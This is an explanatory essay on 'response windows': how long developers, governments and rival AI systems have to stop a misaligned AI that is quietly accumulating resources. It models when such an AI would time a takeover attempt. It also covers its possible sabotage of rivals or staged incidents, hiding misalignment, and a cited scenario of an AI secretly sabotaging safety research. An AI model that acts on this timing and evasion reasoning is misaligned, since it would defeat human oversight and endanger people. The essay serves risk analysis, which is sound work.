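# Response windows for humans and rival AI systems while an AI slowly acquires resources

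## What is a response window?

A response window is the time others have to stop an AI that is gathering resources against their wishes. The window opens when they could first learn of the accumulation and closes when they can no longer stop the AI. These others may be the company that built the AI, a government, or the people running a competing system.

The idea comes from the debate over loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Even an extremely capable AI can lack chips, electricity and factories, which take months or years to obtain. People may therefore have time to react even if the AI's abilities rise as fast as some accounts of loss of control suppose. The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment alone does not make an AI accumulate resources. The philosopher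 Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. The system causes harm without trying to acquire more than it has.

### Why an AI would gather resources

The usual argument is called instrumental convergence. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that trades shares have different goals, but both would do better with more computing power (compute) and worse if someone switched them off. So an observer who knows nothing about an AI's final goal can still guess some of what it would find useful in pursuing that goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists money, compute, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence among them. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, because having more options makes it more likely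 that one of them leads to an outcome the agent prefers.

Carlsmith's practical example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Neither team earned rewards for holding objects, but both learned to seize blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. The simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much the agents planned.

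Most people do not spend their lives seeking power, which is an obvious objection to the argument that AIs would. Carlsmith answers that this is largely because power is so hard to get. Hardly anyone tries to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort so rarely succeeds, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If that is right, fewer AIs would seek resources that are slower or harder to get. An AI whose task ends this afternoon has no use for a power station that opens in five years. The argument therefore applies best to AIs with large, long-term goals.

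Philosophers disagree about how much even this establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences supports a version of the thesis strong enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the thesis. He models an agent with randomly drawn goals making a branching series of decisions, and finds that power is useful for most such goals. He also proves that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks all of the agent's options, so knowing that power is useful is not enough to predict what the agent will choose. Prediction improves for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that is just starting to accumulate resources slowly may be far from that position, which makes its early behaviour the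 hardest to predict from theory. Whether such an AI will exist is therefore an open question, and the response window matters only if one does.

### Why money does not become a data centre at once

Suppose that the AI has money, honestly earned or not. It still faces friction, which is anything that lengthens the time between seeking a resource and being able to use it. Four examples:

- **Grid connection.** US power projects that came online in 2025 had spent a median of five years between requesting a connection and operating commercially, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.
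- **Delivery.** A buyer who would rather generate electricity on site faces a wait of about five years for a gas turbine, a Mitsubishi Power executive said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).
- **Construction.** Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, and as many as half of those due in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).
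- **Identity checks.** A bank or cloud provider may want to know who its customer is, and an AI with no legal identity would need a person or a company to stand in for it.

These waits partly overlap. A builder can pour concrete while the turbine is on order, so the completion date depends more on the slowest item than on the sum of the waits. Some waits can also be shortened or avoided. Utilities sometimes offer data centres a provisional connection, which they can interrupt when the grid is under strain, and an AI that rents or steals time on existing machines skips construction. The long delays apply to new physical capacity, so they might hardly affect an AI whose plans need only a modest amount of compute.

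### Blocking and delaying

Some obstacles block an AI instead of only slowing it down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends building safeguards on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. One of its examples is autonomous machinery whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation before it will act. If humans hold the key and the cryptography is sound, waiting ten years brings the AI no closer to controlling the machine. A turbine order with a five-year wait only delays the AI, because the turbine arrives at the end.

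Whether an obstacle blocks an AI or only delays it depends on the AI as well as the obstacle. A bank that opens accounts only in person would block an AI with no human helpers, but would delay one that can hire somebody by perhaps a week. A permit refusal is a block if it applies everywhere, but only a delay if the AI can apply in another county. Most of the frictions in the list above look like delays for any AI with money and a few willing or unwitting people to act for it.

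Friction that blocks an AI from acquiring resources protects people even if nobody responds. If friction only delays the AI, the delay matters mainly because of what humans and rival AI systems do in the meantime. They may discover the accumulation and stop it, or they may become strong enough that it no longer gives the AI what it was after. If they do neither, the AI ends up with the same chips, turbines and buildings at a later date.

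The word "mainly" is there because delay might also harm an AI that faces no opposition. Whether it does depends on the AI's goals and on its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something stops, replaces or overtakes it while it is still accumulating resources.

### Where the window opens and closes

The response window closes at the point of no return, after which nothing others can do would stop the AI. Visible harm may not have begun by then. Kokotajlo makes this argument about AI risk as a whole in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that the date that matters is when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much, which could be years before any AI holds political control. In one of his examples, AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow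 them down, so it is already too late even though nobody has seized anything. He adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years rather than on one day, and they can disagree about when during that decline the point of no return occurs.

Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The point of no return is when it becomes impossible. Before then, a response can still work, though it may do ruinous damage. At the extreme, Gruetzemacher contemplates shutting down power grids.

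In a hypothetical example, an AI needs 24 months to assemble the compute, energy and factory capacity it wants.

- In month 0 it starts placing orders through companies that it controls.
- In month 6 the first signs become visible to an outsider who looks.
- In month 20 it passes the point of no return. It does not have everything yet, but it has enough that nobody can stop it from getting the rest.
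- In month 24 it is finished.

The response window is 20 − 6 = 14 months. It is shorter than the 24 months the accumulation takes because there is nothing to find in the first six months and nothing anyone can do in the last four.

Extra friction therefore does not always widen the window. If a delivery slips by six months between month 6 and month 20, the point of no return moves to month 26 and the window grows to 20 months. If the slip comes earlier, while the project is still invisible, the window starts and ends six months later but still lasts 14 months. If it comes after month 20, only the finishing date changes. Friction can also widen the window without slowing the AI, as when a permit application reveals the project in month 3 and adds three months.

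Fourteen months is also less than it sounds, because a response takes time of its own. The standard way to divide up that time comes from economics. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, was asking why governments that try to steady an economy so often act late, and he split the delay into three parts. With the names that are now common, and with an AI in place of a recession, they are:

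- the **recognition lag**, the time it takes to notice the problem;
- the **decision lag**, the time it takes to agree on a response;
- the **implementation lag**, the time it takes to carry the response out until it has its effect.

The response arrives in time if the three lags, counted from the first visible sign, add up to less than the window. In the invented example, suppose that recognition takes five months, decision four and implementation six. The authorities then know about the AI in month 11, nine months before the point of no return, but they finish responding in month 21, one month too late. Friedman pointed out that the recognition lag could even be negative if someone forecast the trouble accurately and acted before it came, though he had a low opinion of forecasters' record.

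The economist Li Gan already uses the term "response window" for a contest between states. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that agree to pause AI development, after which the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own programme before the cheat draws level:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

In Gan's illustrative calibration, catch-up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does. It takes 5.74 months if the cheating starts two years into the pause, because both countries' stocks of computing hardware have kept growing. If the cheating were discovered after ten months and the restart were immediate, that would be soon enough in the first case but far too late in the second. Gan counts from the start of the cheating, whereas the 14 months above run from the first visible sign.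 His numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they illustrate how a window can shrink while everyone keeps to the rules.

### People and rivals

A rival is another AI system, developer or state whose growth or actions limit what the AI can achieve. Gan's two countries are rivals in this sense. A world is multipolar if it has several AIs or developers of comparable power and none can dominate the rest. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes one way this could happen, in which treaties or other outside pressures hold every system back before any gets far ahead. A shift in the balance of power could still produce a single winner.

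Such a winner would have a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points* defines it more strictly, as having an effective answer to every move that opponents could make. A decisive strategic advantage is different from a point of no return. An AI that had copied itself onto so many machines that nobody could ever remove it would be past the point of no return, but it might still be far too weak to dominate anyone. A decisive advantage also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI that takes two years to gather its resources has a smaller version of the same problem, since resources that would have been overwhelming when it ordered them may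 be ordinary by the time they arrive.

A regulator, a court or the AI's own developer can stop the AI only if somebody notices the accumulation and then chooses to act, so all three lags apply and only the 14 months count. A rival can respond in the same way, and Gan's leading country has to, but a rival can also limit the AI just by carrying on with its own business. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months. A rival growing at that rate would hold about ten times its original compute by month 20 of the example, even if it didn't know about the AI. That growth starts in month 0 and isn't delayed by the six months in which the accumulation is invisible. However, the AI is growing over the same period, and the rival also has to wait for its turbines.

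## Would delay cost an AI anything if nobody could respond?

Suppose nobody opposes an AI. Its developer never checks on it, no government would act against it, and no other AI is growing alongside it. It wants a large amount of computing capacity but must wait five years for permits and deliveries. If the AI loses almost nothing by waiting, delay in the real world matters mainly because others can use the time. If it loses a lot, delay protects people even when nobody does anything.

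### Why waiting could be cheap

The best-known argument about what is lost through delay concerns humanity. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling space forgoes more than ten trillion people who could have existed, even on his most conservative assumptions. He still concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause last years or decades. Such a delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of what a permanent failure would. By his estimate, reducing the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

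The expansion of space also gives an AI little reason to hurry, although it puts some galaxies out of reach every year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region our civilisation could ever affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or three galaxies. At that rate, waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion.

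For some goals, an AI might even benefit from waiting. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, therefore argue that a civilisation could do 10^30 times as much computing by saving its energy for the far future. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) is a published reply to their argument. In any case, the cooling over a five-year delay would make no noticeable difference.

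This reasoning also applies to an AI that wants as much of something as possible over a very long time and does not much mind when it starts. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes that an advanced AI might be "functionally immortal", so even decades would seem inconsequential to it. He expects such an AI to spend the time gathering resources and trust, and to make no openly hostile move until resistance would be negligible. His argument is about what would be rational for such a system, not how any existing one behaves.

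An AI that is immortal in this sense does not age, but someone can still delete it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much the risk of death matters to the case for delay. It considers people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and finds that long delays are rarely in their interest. In its simplest model, superintelligence would extend their remaining lives to about 1,400 years, so launching it at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above roughly 97%. The 2003 argument supported patience because it counted all the people who might ever live, whereas the 2026 paper supports haste because the people it counts may die waiting. Bostrom separates the chance of dying from "pure time preference", which means caring less about something simply because it happens later, and an analysis of an AI's patience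 should do the same.

### The value-of-waiting formula

In symbols, the separation looks like this:

value of waiting T years = final value × exp(−rT) × exp(−λT)

The final value is what the resources would be worth to the AI if it had them now. The discount rate, r, is how fast that value shrinks each year from delay alone. The AI's chance of still being on course after T years is exp(−λT), where λ (lambda) is the hazard rate per year. The exponential function, exp, applies a constant rate of loss continuously.

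Suppose r is 0.01% a year. That is roughly the impatience of an AI that expects to use the resources for 10,000 years, since it loses five of those years if it delays by five. Over five years, rT is 0.0005 and exp(−0.0005) is 0.9995, so the AI loses about 0.05%. With an added hazard of 10% a year, the exponent becomes −(0.0005 + 0.5) = −0.5005. Since exp(−0.5005) is about 0.61, the loss rises to about 39%.

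| Length of wait | Loss with no hazard | Loss with a hazard of 1% a year | Loss with a hazard of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30 years | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |

For an AI this patient, nearly all the loss from waiting comes from the hazard. The bottom row is a problem for Yampolskiy's scenario, because an AI that waits 30 years under a hazard of 10% a year almost certainly fails, however little it minds waiting. Waiting for decades is sensible only for an AI that is already very safe. To keep its loss below 10% over 30 years, it needs a hazard below about 0.34% a year, or one chance in 300.

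Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a step-by-step version of the same calculation. His AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each later step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance per step that humans shut it down. The two factors multiply, as in the formula. The AI's future is worth 100 units without the risk of shutdown and about 50 with it. The 1% risk halves the value because it is as large as the 1% discount per step. The AI in this model gains no strength by waiting, so the model cannot be used to determine when an AI that is still gaining strength should stop waiting and act.

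### What the hazard consists of

The 10% is an illustration and not an estimate. What matters for the central claim is where the hazard comes from, and it has at least four sources:

- **Human intervention.** A developer, regulator or court discovers the accumulation and stops it.
- **Rivals.** A rival gets the resources first, obstructs the AI or outgrows it.
- **Changed goals.** The developer retrains the AI, which keeps running but now pursues something else. Judged by its old goals, the AI has lost.
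- **Accidents.** A fire, corrupted files or the bankruptcy of a hosting company ends the project without anyone intending it.

If these causes are independent, their rates add up to λ, and each cause's share of λ is the chance that it is the one that ends the project, if any of them does. "Delay matters mainly because others can act" then means that human intervention and rivals together make up more than half of r + λ. Whether this holds can differ between AIs with the same total hazard, as two invented examples show.

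| | AI that others watch closely | AI that its developer often retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, per year | 5% | 1% |
| Rivals, per year | 3% | 1% |
| Changed goals, per year | 1% | 6% |
| Accidents, per year | 1% | 2% |
| Loss over five years | 39% | 39% |
| Loss if humans and rivals did nothing | 10% | 33% |

If nobody could respond, the AI in the left-hand column would lose little by waiting. The other AI would still lose nearly as much as it would otherwise, mainly because its goals may be different in five years.

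Retraining is the hardest of the four to classify, because people do it. It counts as human intervention if a developer retrains an AI after discovering what it has been buying, but if the developer retrains it because a new version is due, the AI loses its goals without anyone having responded to it. A copy running on machines outside the developer's control would avoid both kinds of retraining. Retraining may also change a goal only slightly, and an annual update that removes 5% of what the AI originally cared about works like an extra hazard of about 5% a year.

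Some evidence suggests that AI systems would count such changes as losses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment that measured language models' preferences between pairs of outcomes, then asked the models to rate a future in which a given preference had flipped. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped. The experiment recorded stated preferences and does not show that current models actively resist retraining.

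Delay can hurt the AI without helping people. Routine retraining in the meantime could replace one unwanted goal with another, and the AI would then pursue the new goal with the turbines and chips it had already ordered.

### AIs for which the claim fails

The claim fails most clearly for an AI with a deadline, because a turbine that arrives after the deadline is useless to it, whatever humans and rivals do. Carlsmith makes a similar point about training in *Scheming AIs* (2023). If no takeover is feasible for at least six months, an AI that cares only about its reward within a shorter training episode has no incentive to work towards one. He adds that anyone reassured by a short horizon needs to make sure it really is short.

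It also fails for an AI that discounts steeply. With r at 50% a year, a five-year wait reduces the payoff's value by 92% with no hazard and by 95% with a hazard of 10% a year. Friction would probably deter such an AI from starting. In Saklakov's model, an AI that halves the value of each successive step does not seize control even when it faces a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. He considers such an agent less worrying but notes that it might also be bad at long-term tasks.

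In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum of money soon or a larger one later. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, with a rate, k, below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. This is still far steeper than 0.01% a year. If k is a rate per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a k of 0.005 reduces the value of a reward a year away by about 65%.

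Plugging that figure into the formula would be a mistake. The formula assumes that r stays constant, whereas *Utility Engineering* found that larger models come closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is strongest over short delays and fades over long ones. That analysis left out models with inconsistent answers, and there may be many of them. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not fit normal discounting at all. Choices about sums of money may also be poor evidence of how an AI would value its own long-term goals.

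Whether a model accounts for a deadline also seems to depend on its capability. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. They set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model at the centre of their study chose the larger sum anyway about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. So the systems most able to accumulate resources may also be the ones that account for deadlines.

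Impatience may not last, either. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) considers an AI whose preferences about timing conflict from one moment to the next. Such an AI might want to rewrite those preferences but wait until it was free of human control. An AI that looks too impatient to be dangerous could then become patient when humans can no longer control it.

Even a patient AI can lose money and hardware value by waiting. If chips lose a fifth of their value each year, five years in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection leaves about a third of it. A careful buyer would avoid most of that loss by ordering the chips last. Even the dormant civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues imagine could not wait for ever, because slow cosmological processes would erode their machines and data. Running costs are a more immediate limit, unless the AI earns enough to cover them. An AI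 that has $60 million and spends $2 million a month more than it earns would run out of money in 30 months, whatever its discount rate.

Finally, the claim fails where friction blocks the AI completely, as a sound cryptographic lock does. T in the formula is then infinite, so waiting has zero value no matter how patient the AI is.

That leaves AIs with large, lasting goals that are unlikely to be changed, enough income to support themselves and nothing blocking them outright. For these AIs, the claim holds as long as humans and rivals are a bigger threat than accidents. They are a narrower class than "any misaligned AI", but they include the systems that worry Bostrom and Yampolskiy most.

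### When vigilance fades

So far λ has stayed constant, but Yampolskiy argues that a patient AI could make it fall. As the AI became part of energy grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, people would come to depend on it, and over decades this would weaken their ability to respond. Waiting would then improve the AI's prospects, because the risk of a response would fall each year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related danger in which apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and society complacent, without any plan on the AI's part.

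The formula can account for this if the sum of each year's hazard replaces λT. If the chance of human intervention for the closely watched AI in the table falls from 5% in the first year to 1% in the fifth, and nothing else changes, the five-year loss drops from 39% to 33%. If human intervention were impossible from the start, the loss would still be 22%, because the risks from rivals, retraining and accidents don't depend on regulators' attention. Declining vigilance therefore helps an AI most when it has no serious rivals.

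The hazard could also rise if monitoring improved, or if a scandal involving another AI system led people to look harder at all of them. If the total hazard climbed from 10% in the first year to 18% in the fifth, the loss would be about 50%. Yampolskiy's argument gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall, but it does not show that this effect would outweigh the pressures raising it. Experts also disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time.

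If vigilance does fade, the timing of friction matters as well as its length. In the example, there would be a 5% chance that humans step in during an extra year of delay at the start, provided there was already something for them to find, but only a 1% chance if the extra year came at the end.

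## When would an AI with rivals act early instead of waiting?

Instead of waiting for all its resources to arrive, the AI could make an early attempt, meaning an open move to get past the point of no return with whatever it has at the time. In the 24-month example, an AI that had half its chips in month 12 could make an attempt then instead of staying quiet until month 20. An early attempt is more likely to fail, but an AI that keeps waiting may never get to make one.

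If an early attempt succeeds, the response window closes sooner than anyone watching the AI's orders and deliveries would have expected. If it fails, people learn about the AI while they can still respond to it and to others like it.

### The stopping rule

Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt at time t succeeds. As before, the AI's chance of still being on course at that time is exp(−λt). So:

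overall chance = p(t) × exp(−λt)

If p′ is the speed at which p is rising, waiting a little longer increases the first factor at the proportional rate p′/p and shrinks the second at the rate λ. The AI therefore gains by waiting as long as

p′/p > λ

and should act once p′/p falls to λ. An impatient AI would add its discount rate to λ.

With a hazard of 10% a year, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 20% to 24%, a proportional gain of 20%, but not if it raises the chance from 90% to 94%, a gain of only about 4%. An AI may therefore act when it is still far from certain of success. Suppose its chance starts at zero and rises by four percentage points a year. With a hazard of 10%, it should act after ten years, when the chance is 40%. With a hazard of 5%, it should wait until the chance reaches 80%, and with a hazard of 1%, it should wait the full 25 years for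 certainty.

The rule also explains why the AI in Saklakov's model should either seize control at once or never do so. The AI is certain to succeed whenever it tries, so p′ is zero, and the loss from trying is fixed.

Anything that raises the hazard, including the threat of human action, makes the AI act sooner and with worse odds. When Saklakov adds a human authority to his model, people who know that the AI would gain from a confrontation do best to shut it down first. An AI that expects this has a further reason to move before they do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same trap, in which both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

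Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out a similar rule for a state that has a secret way into an enemy's computers. They define persistence as the chance that the way in, if left unused, will still work next year. The enemy may find and patch the flaw before then. In their example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. If persistence is 10%, the state should attack even on a roll of one, but if it is 100%, the state should wait for a four or higher. A hazard of 10% a year corresponds to a persistence of about 90%.

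Axelrod and Iliev think the designers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled Iranian centrifuges, were under pressure to use it soon because it relied on four undiscovered flaws that might have been found and fixed if they had waited. They also find that a state should be more patient if using a vulnerability would reveal it. An AI would have a similar reason to wait, since a failed takeover attempt would probably expose it. But the state in their model waits for a better occasion, whereas the AI waits to become stronger, so only the general logic carries over.

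### When new rivals dilute the odds

A simple model replaces the constant hazard with a growing number of rivals. Suppose that an AI has to overcome humanity first and then every other AI whose goals conflict with its own. If all the AIs have an equal chance in the second contest, then:

overall chance = p(t) / N(t)

Here p(t) is the chance of success against humans and N(t) is the effective number of AIs, counting the AI itself. A newcomer with half the usual prospects counts as half an AI, and a newcomer with much better technology than its predecessors counts as more than one AI.

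In the table below, p starts at 1% and N at one. The growth rates are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Time of attempt | Overall chance if p doubles yearly and N grows by half | Overall chance if p grows by half yearly and N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 1% |
| 2 years | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 years | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6.6 years | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 years | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the AI gains strength faster than rivals appear, so it waits about 6.6 years, until p reaches 100%. After that, each new rival only reduces its odds. In the right-hand column, the best time to act is now, when p is 1%, and the same would be true if p started at 10% or 0.01%. An AI that is growing slowly therefore has reason to act early, however weak it is.

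The same stopping rule applies. N growing by 50% a year has the same effect as a hazard of about 41% a year, or about 69% if N doubles each year.

Such an AI may also prefer a quick plan to a reliable one. Suppose the number of AIs, N, grows by half each year, and a second plan's chance of defeating humans triples each year but never exceeds 50%. The plan reaches 50% after about three and a half years, when there are only about four AIs. Its overall chance of success is then nearly 12%, compared with 6.8% for the plan that is certain to defeat humanity.

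Friction, such as slow permits and deliveries, makes p grow more slowly. If it stretches the doubling time in the middle column from one year to two, p grows by about 41% a year while rivals grow by 50%. The AI's best moment to act then moves from 6.6 years away to now, and its chance of success against humanity at that moment falls from 100% to 1%. Friction that affects only one AI could therefore make it reckless. If friction slows the rivals to the same degree, it only postpones the attempt, because the overall chance still peaks at 6.8% but does so after 13 years.

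The AI could also try to slow its rivals, for example by sabotaging other developers or by staging an incident that frightens governments into restricting new systems. Suppose the right-hand column applies, but in year 3 the AI does this, which halves its own chance but cuts the growth of N to 20% a year. Its overall chance would eventually rise to about 2%, twice what it would get by acting now. If the effort took until year 6, the later peak would be only about 0.4%, and the AI would do better to act at the start.

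The division by N is the weakest part of the model because it assumes that the AIs fight one another only after humanity has lost. If the move that defeated humanity also defeated every other AI, newcomers would not dilute the prize in this way, but they would have a strong reason to stop whichever AI came closest to making that move.

### Twenty laboratories

Rivals can also win before the AI makes its attempt. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have an AI with a takeover plan that has a 20% chance of working. One of the AIs could perfect its plan by waiting, but the other 19 would make their attempts in the meantime. The chance that all 19 fail is 0.8^19, or about 1.4%. Waiting would therefore reduce the AI's chance of success from 20% to about 1.4%, even though its plan would be perfect by then.

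The result depends on the number of rivals. With seven, the chance that they all fail is 21%, so waiting for the perfect plan would be slightly better than acting with a 20% chance of success. It also depends on the AIs reaching this level of ability at about the same time. An AI that got there well before the others would have time to improve its plan before they could act.

Whether an AI should wait depends as much on what it expects its rivals to do as on how many it has. If each of the 19 rivals had only a one in four chance of making an attempt at all, the patient AI would get its turn about 38% of the time and should wait. The rush is partly self-fulfilling, because each AI hurries if it expects the others to. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a harsher version, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many players in which the first to attack probably wins. Each player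 does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. The AIs in that scenario follow human orders, so a rush to act first doesn't require any AI to be misaligned.

Game theorists have studied the two-player case as a duel. In the version that IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, explains, each player has one bullet, and they take turns either to step closer or to fire. A player who misses is lost, because the opponent can walk up and fire at point-blank range. Each player should fire as soon as

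own chance of hitting now + opponent's chance of hitting next turn ≥ 1

Suppose the chance of a hit rises by ten percentage points with every turn. The player who could fire at 40% should step forward instead, because the opponent's next shot would be at 50% and the two add up to only 90%. The opponent should then fire, because 50% and 60% add up to more than 100%. Without an armed opponent, either player could keep walking until a hit was certain.

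### Successors and retraining

Some of an AI's rivals come from its own developer. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has reason to fear any more capable system, including an improved version of itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that hide their aims but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, and those successors may not share its goals. The developer could make shared goals even less likely by deliberately changing the training data between versions.

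An AI that will be replaced on a fixed date, unlike one facing a constant hazard, risks little by waiting until just before that date. If it has nothing to lose by failing, it should then make an attempt, however poor its odds.

The AI might instead leave the attempt to its successor. Suppose its own attempt would have a 5% chance of success, and failure would lead the developer to start again with a different design. Suppose also that the successor will have a 60% chance. Standing aside is then better if the AI values the successor's victory at more than a twelfth of its own. A modest overlap in goals would be enough, but an AI that cares specifically about its own survival or power gets nothing from a successor's victory.

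The effect of retraining is harder to predict. A model that does well in training only because it has worked out what its trainers reward could do equally well with many different goals. Training would then tend neither to change its goal nor to preserve it, so the goal could drift as a side effect of other changes. An AI that understood this would have to weigh how fast its odds of success were improving against how fast its goal was drifting.

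Whether an AI acts early depends largely on whether it learns to protect its goals from training before it is strong enough for a takeover. If it does, the threat of retraining gives it no reason to hurry. If it becomes strong enough first, the earliest attempt may come from a fairly weak system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Protecting a goal by manipulating one's own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, looks very difficult, which makes this second case more plausible.

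### Failed attempts as warnings

If rivals, successors and retraining force AIs to act before they are ready, most early attempts should fail. People would then see AIs try to take over and lose, perhaps several times, and would take precautions against other AIs. On this argument, competition between AIs helps humanity by revealing the danger, and it makes a slow takeover by a patient, unsuspected AI unlikely.

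The value of a warning depends on how weak the attempts are and on what people do after the first failure. The table assumes that 20 AIs each make one attempt, with independent chances of success.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds if people learn nothing | Chance that one succeeds if the first failure leads people to prevent all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 20% |
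| 5% | 64% | 5% |
| 1% | 18% | 1% |

Even a perfect response to the first attempt can't reduce the risk from that attempt, so early attempts are good news mainly if their chance of success is very low. A series of attempts that each have a 20% chance of success would be a disaster unless people reacted decisively to the first.

People might not recognise a failed early attempt as a warning. An AI that tried and failed to copy itself out of a data centre could leave only some odd activity on a server. The warning might also come late. An AI that acts early because it expects stronger rivals soon may be right, which would leave people little time to prepare. They may not need the warning if those rivals are well aligned, but a few months may not be enough to prepare for misaligned ones.

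If developers retrain or replace every AI that visibly misbehaves, the misaligned AIs that remain will tend to be the ones that hide their misalignment well.

The inference also assumes four things about the AIs themselves. First, it assumes they know about each other. An AI that had never heard of the other 19 laboratories would have no reason to hurry because of them, so laboratories that publish exactly what their systems can do may encourage a rush. But secrecy doesn't guarantee that an AI will wait. Yanovskaya's *Duel* distinguishes noisy duels, in which each player can tell when the other has fired, from silent ones, in which neither can. If both players' accuracy rises evenly from zero to 100%, each player in a noisy duel should fire when accuracy reaches 50%. In a silent duel, each should fire at a random moment, which may come as soon as accuracy reaches one third. An AI that suspects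 it has rivals but cannot watch them may therefore act earlier than one that can.

The second assumption is that the AIs cannot coordinate. If they could make a reliable agreement to wait and share the gains, the pressure to act first would disappear, and so would the warnings.

Third, their goals must be fixed and opposed. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible and one that wants as many pencils as possible are enemies in the long run, but other pairs of AIs might each be fairly content if the other won. Even substantial agreement may not be enough to make an AI wait. In the 20-laboratory example, if the AI loses nothing by failing and the others carry on regardless, it should still act first unless it values a rival's victory at least about 94% as much as its own. If people would respond to the first failure by shutting down all the other AIs, each AI has more reason to rush,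 because only the first to act gets a chance. An AI that doesn't mind having its goals changed has no reason to fear retraining, which also weakens the case for acting early.

The fourth assumption is that the AIs reason well about timing. An AI with a realistic chance of taking over would probably understand the world well, but it might not reason well about its own values or its future versions, because training may never have rewarded that. Some AIs might therefore wait too long and others act too soon. Premature attempts could serve as warnings even where waiting is the better strategy. If 100 AIs each had an independent 2% chance of badly overestimating themselves and acting on it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one premature attempt. The attempts most likely to result from such mistakes are also the most likely to fail.

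Redwood Research describes an imaginary case in which no warning comes. In March 2028 a misaligned AI is doing most of the software engineering at a leading laboratory. It would like to seize power and finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. It does its job, quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. The laboratory deploys its successor that December, which eventually leads to a takeover. The first AI had little to gain by waiting, so the stopping rule alone cannot explain its restraint; it held back because it still had something to lose.

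### What the AI would give up

The calculations so far mostly give the AI nothing if it fails and nothing if it never tries. An AI in that position should accept any odds before a newer model replaces it. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes the comparison more complete by asking how the AI's best plan for taking over compares with the best thing it could do instead. In a later version of the framework, Carlsmith separates four quantities:

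- **Ambition** is how much the AI values the power it would have after succeeding.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
- **Non-rogue satisfaction** is how much it values its best option that does not involve seizing power.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million and has a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and spend the rest of her life in hiding. The gamble is worth $5 million on average, but she may well refuse because she likes her job, objects to theft or dreads prison.

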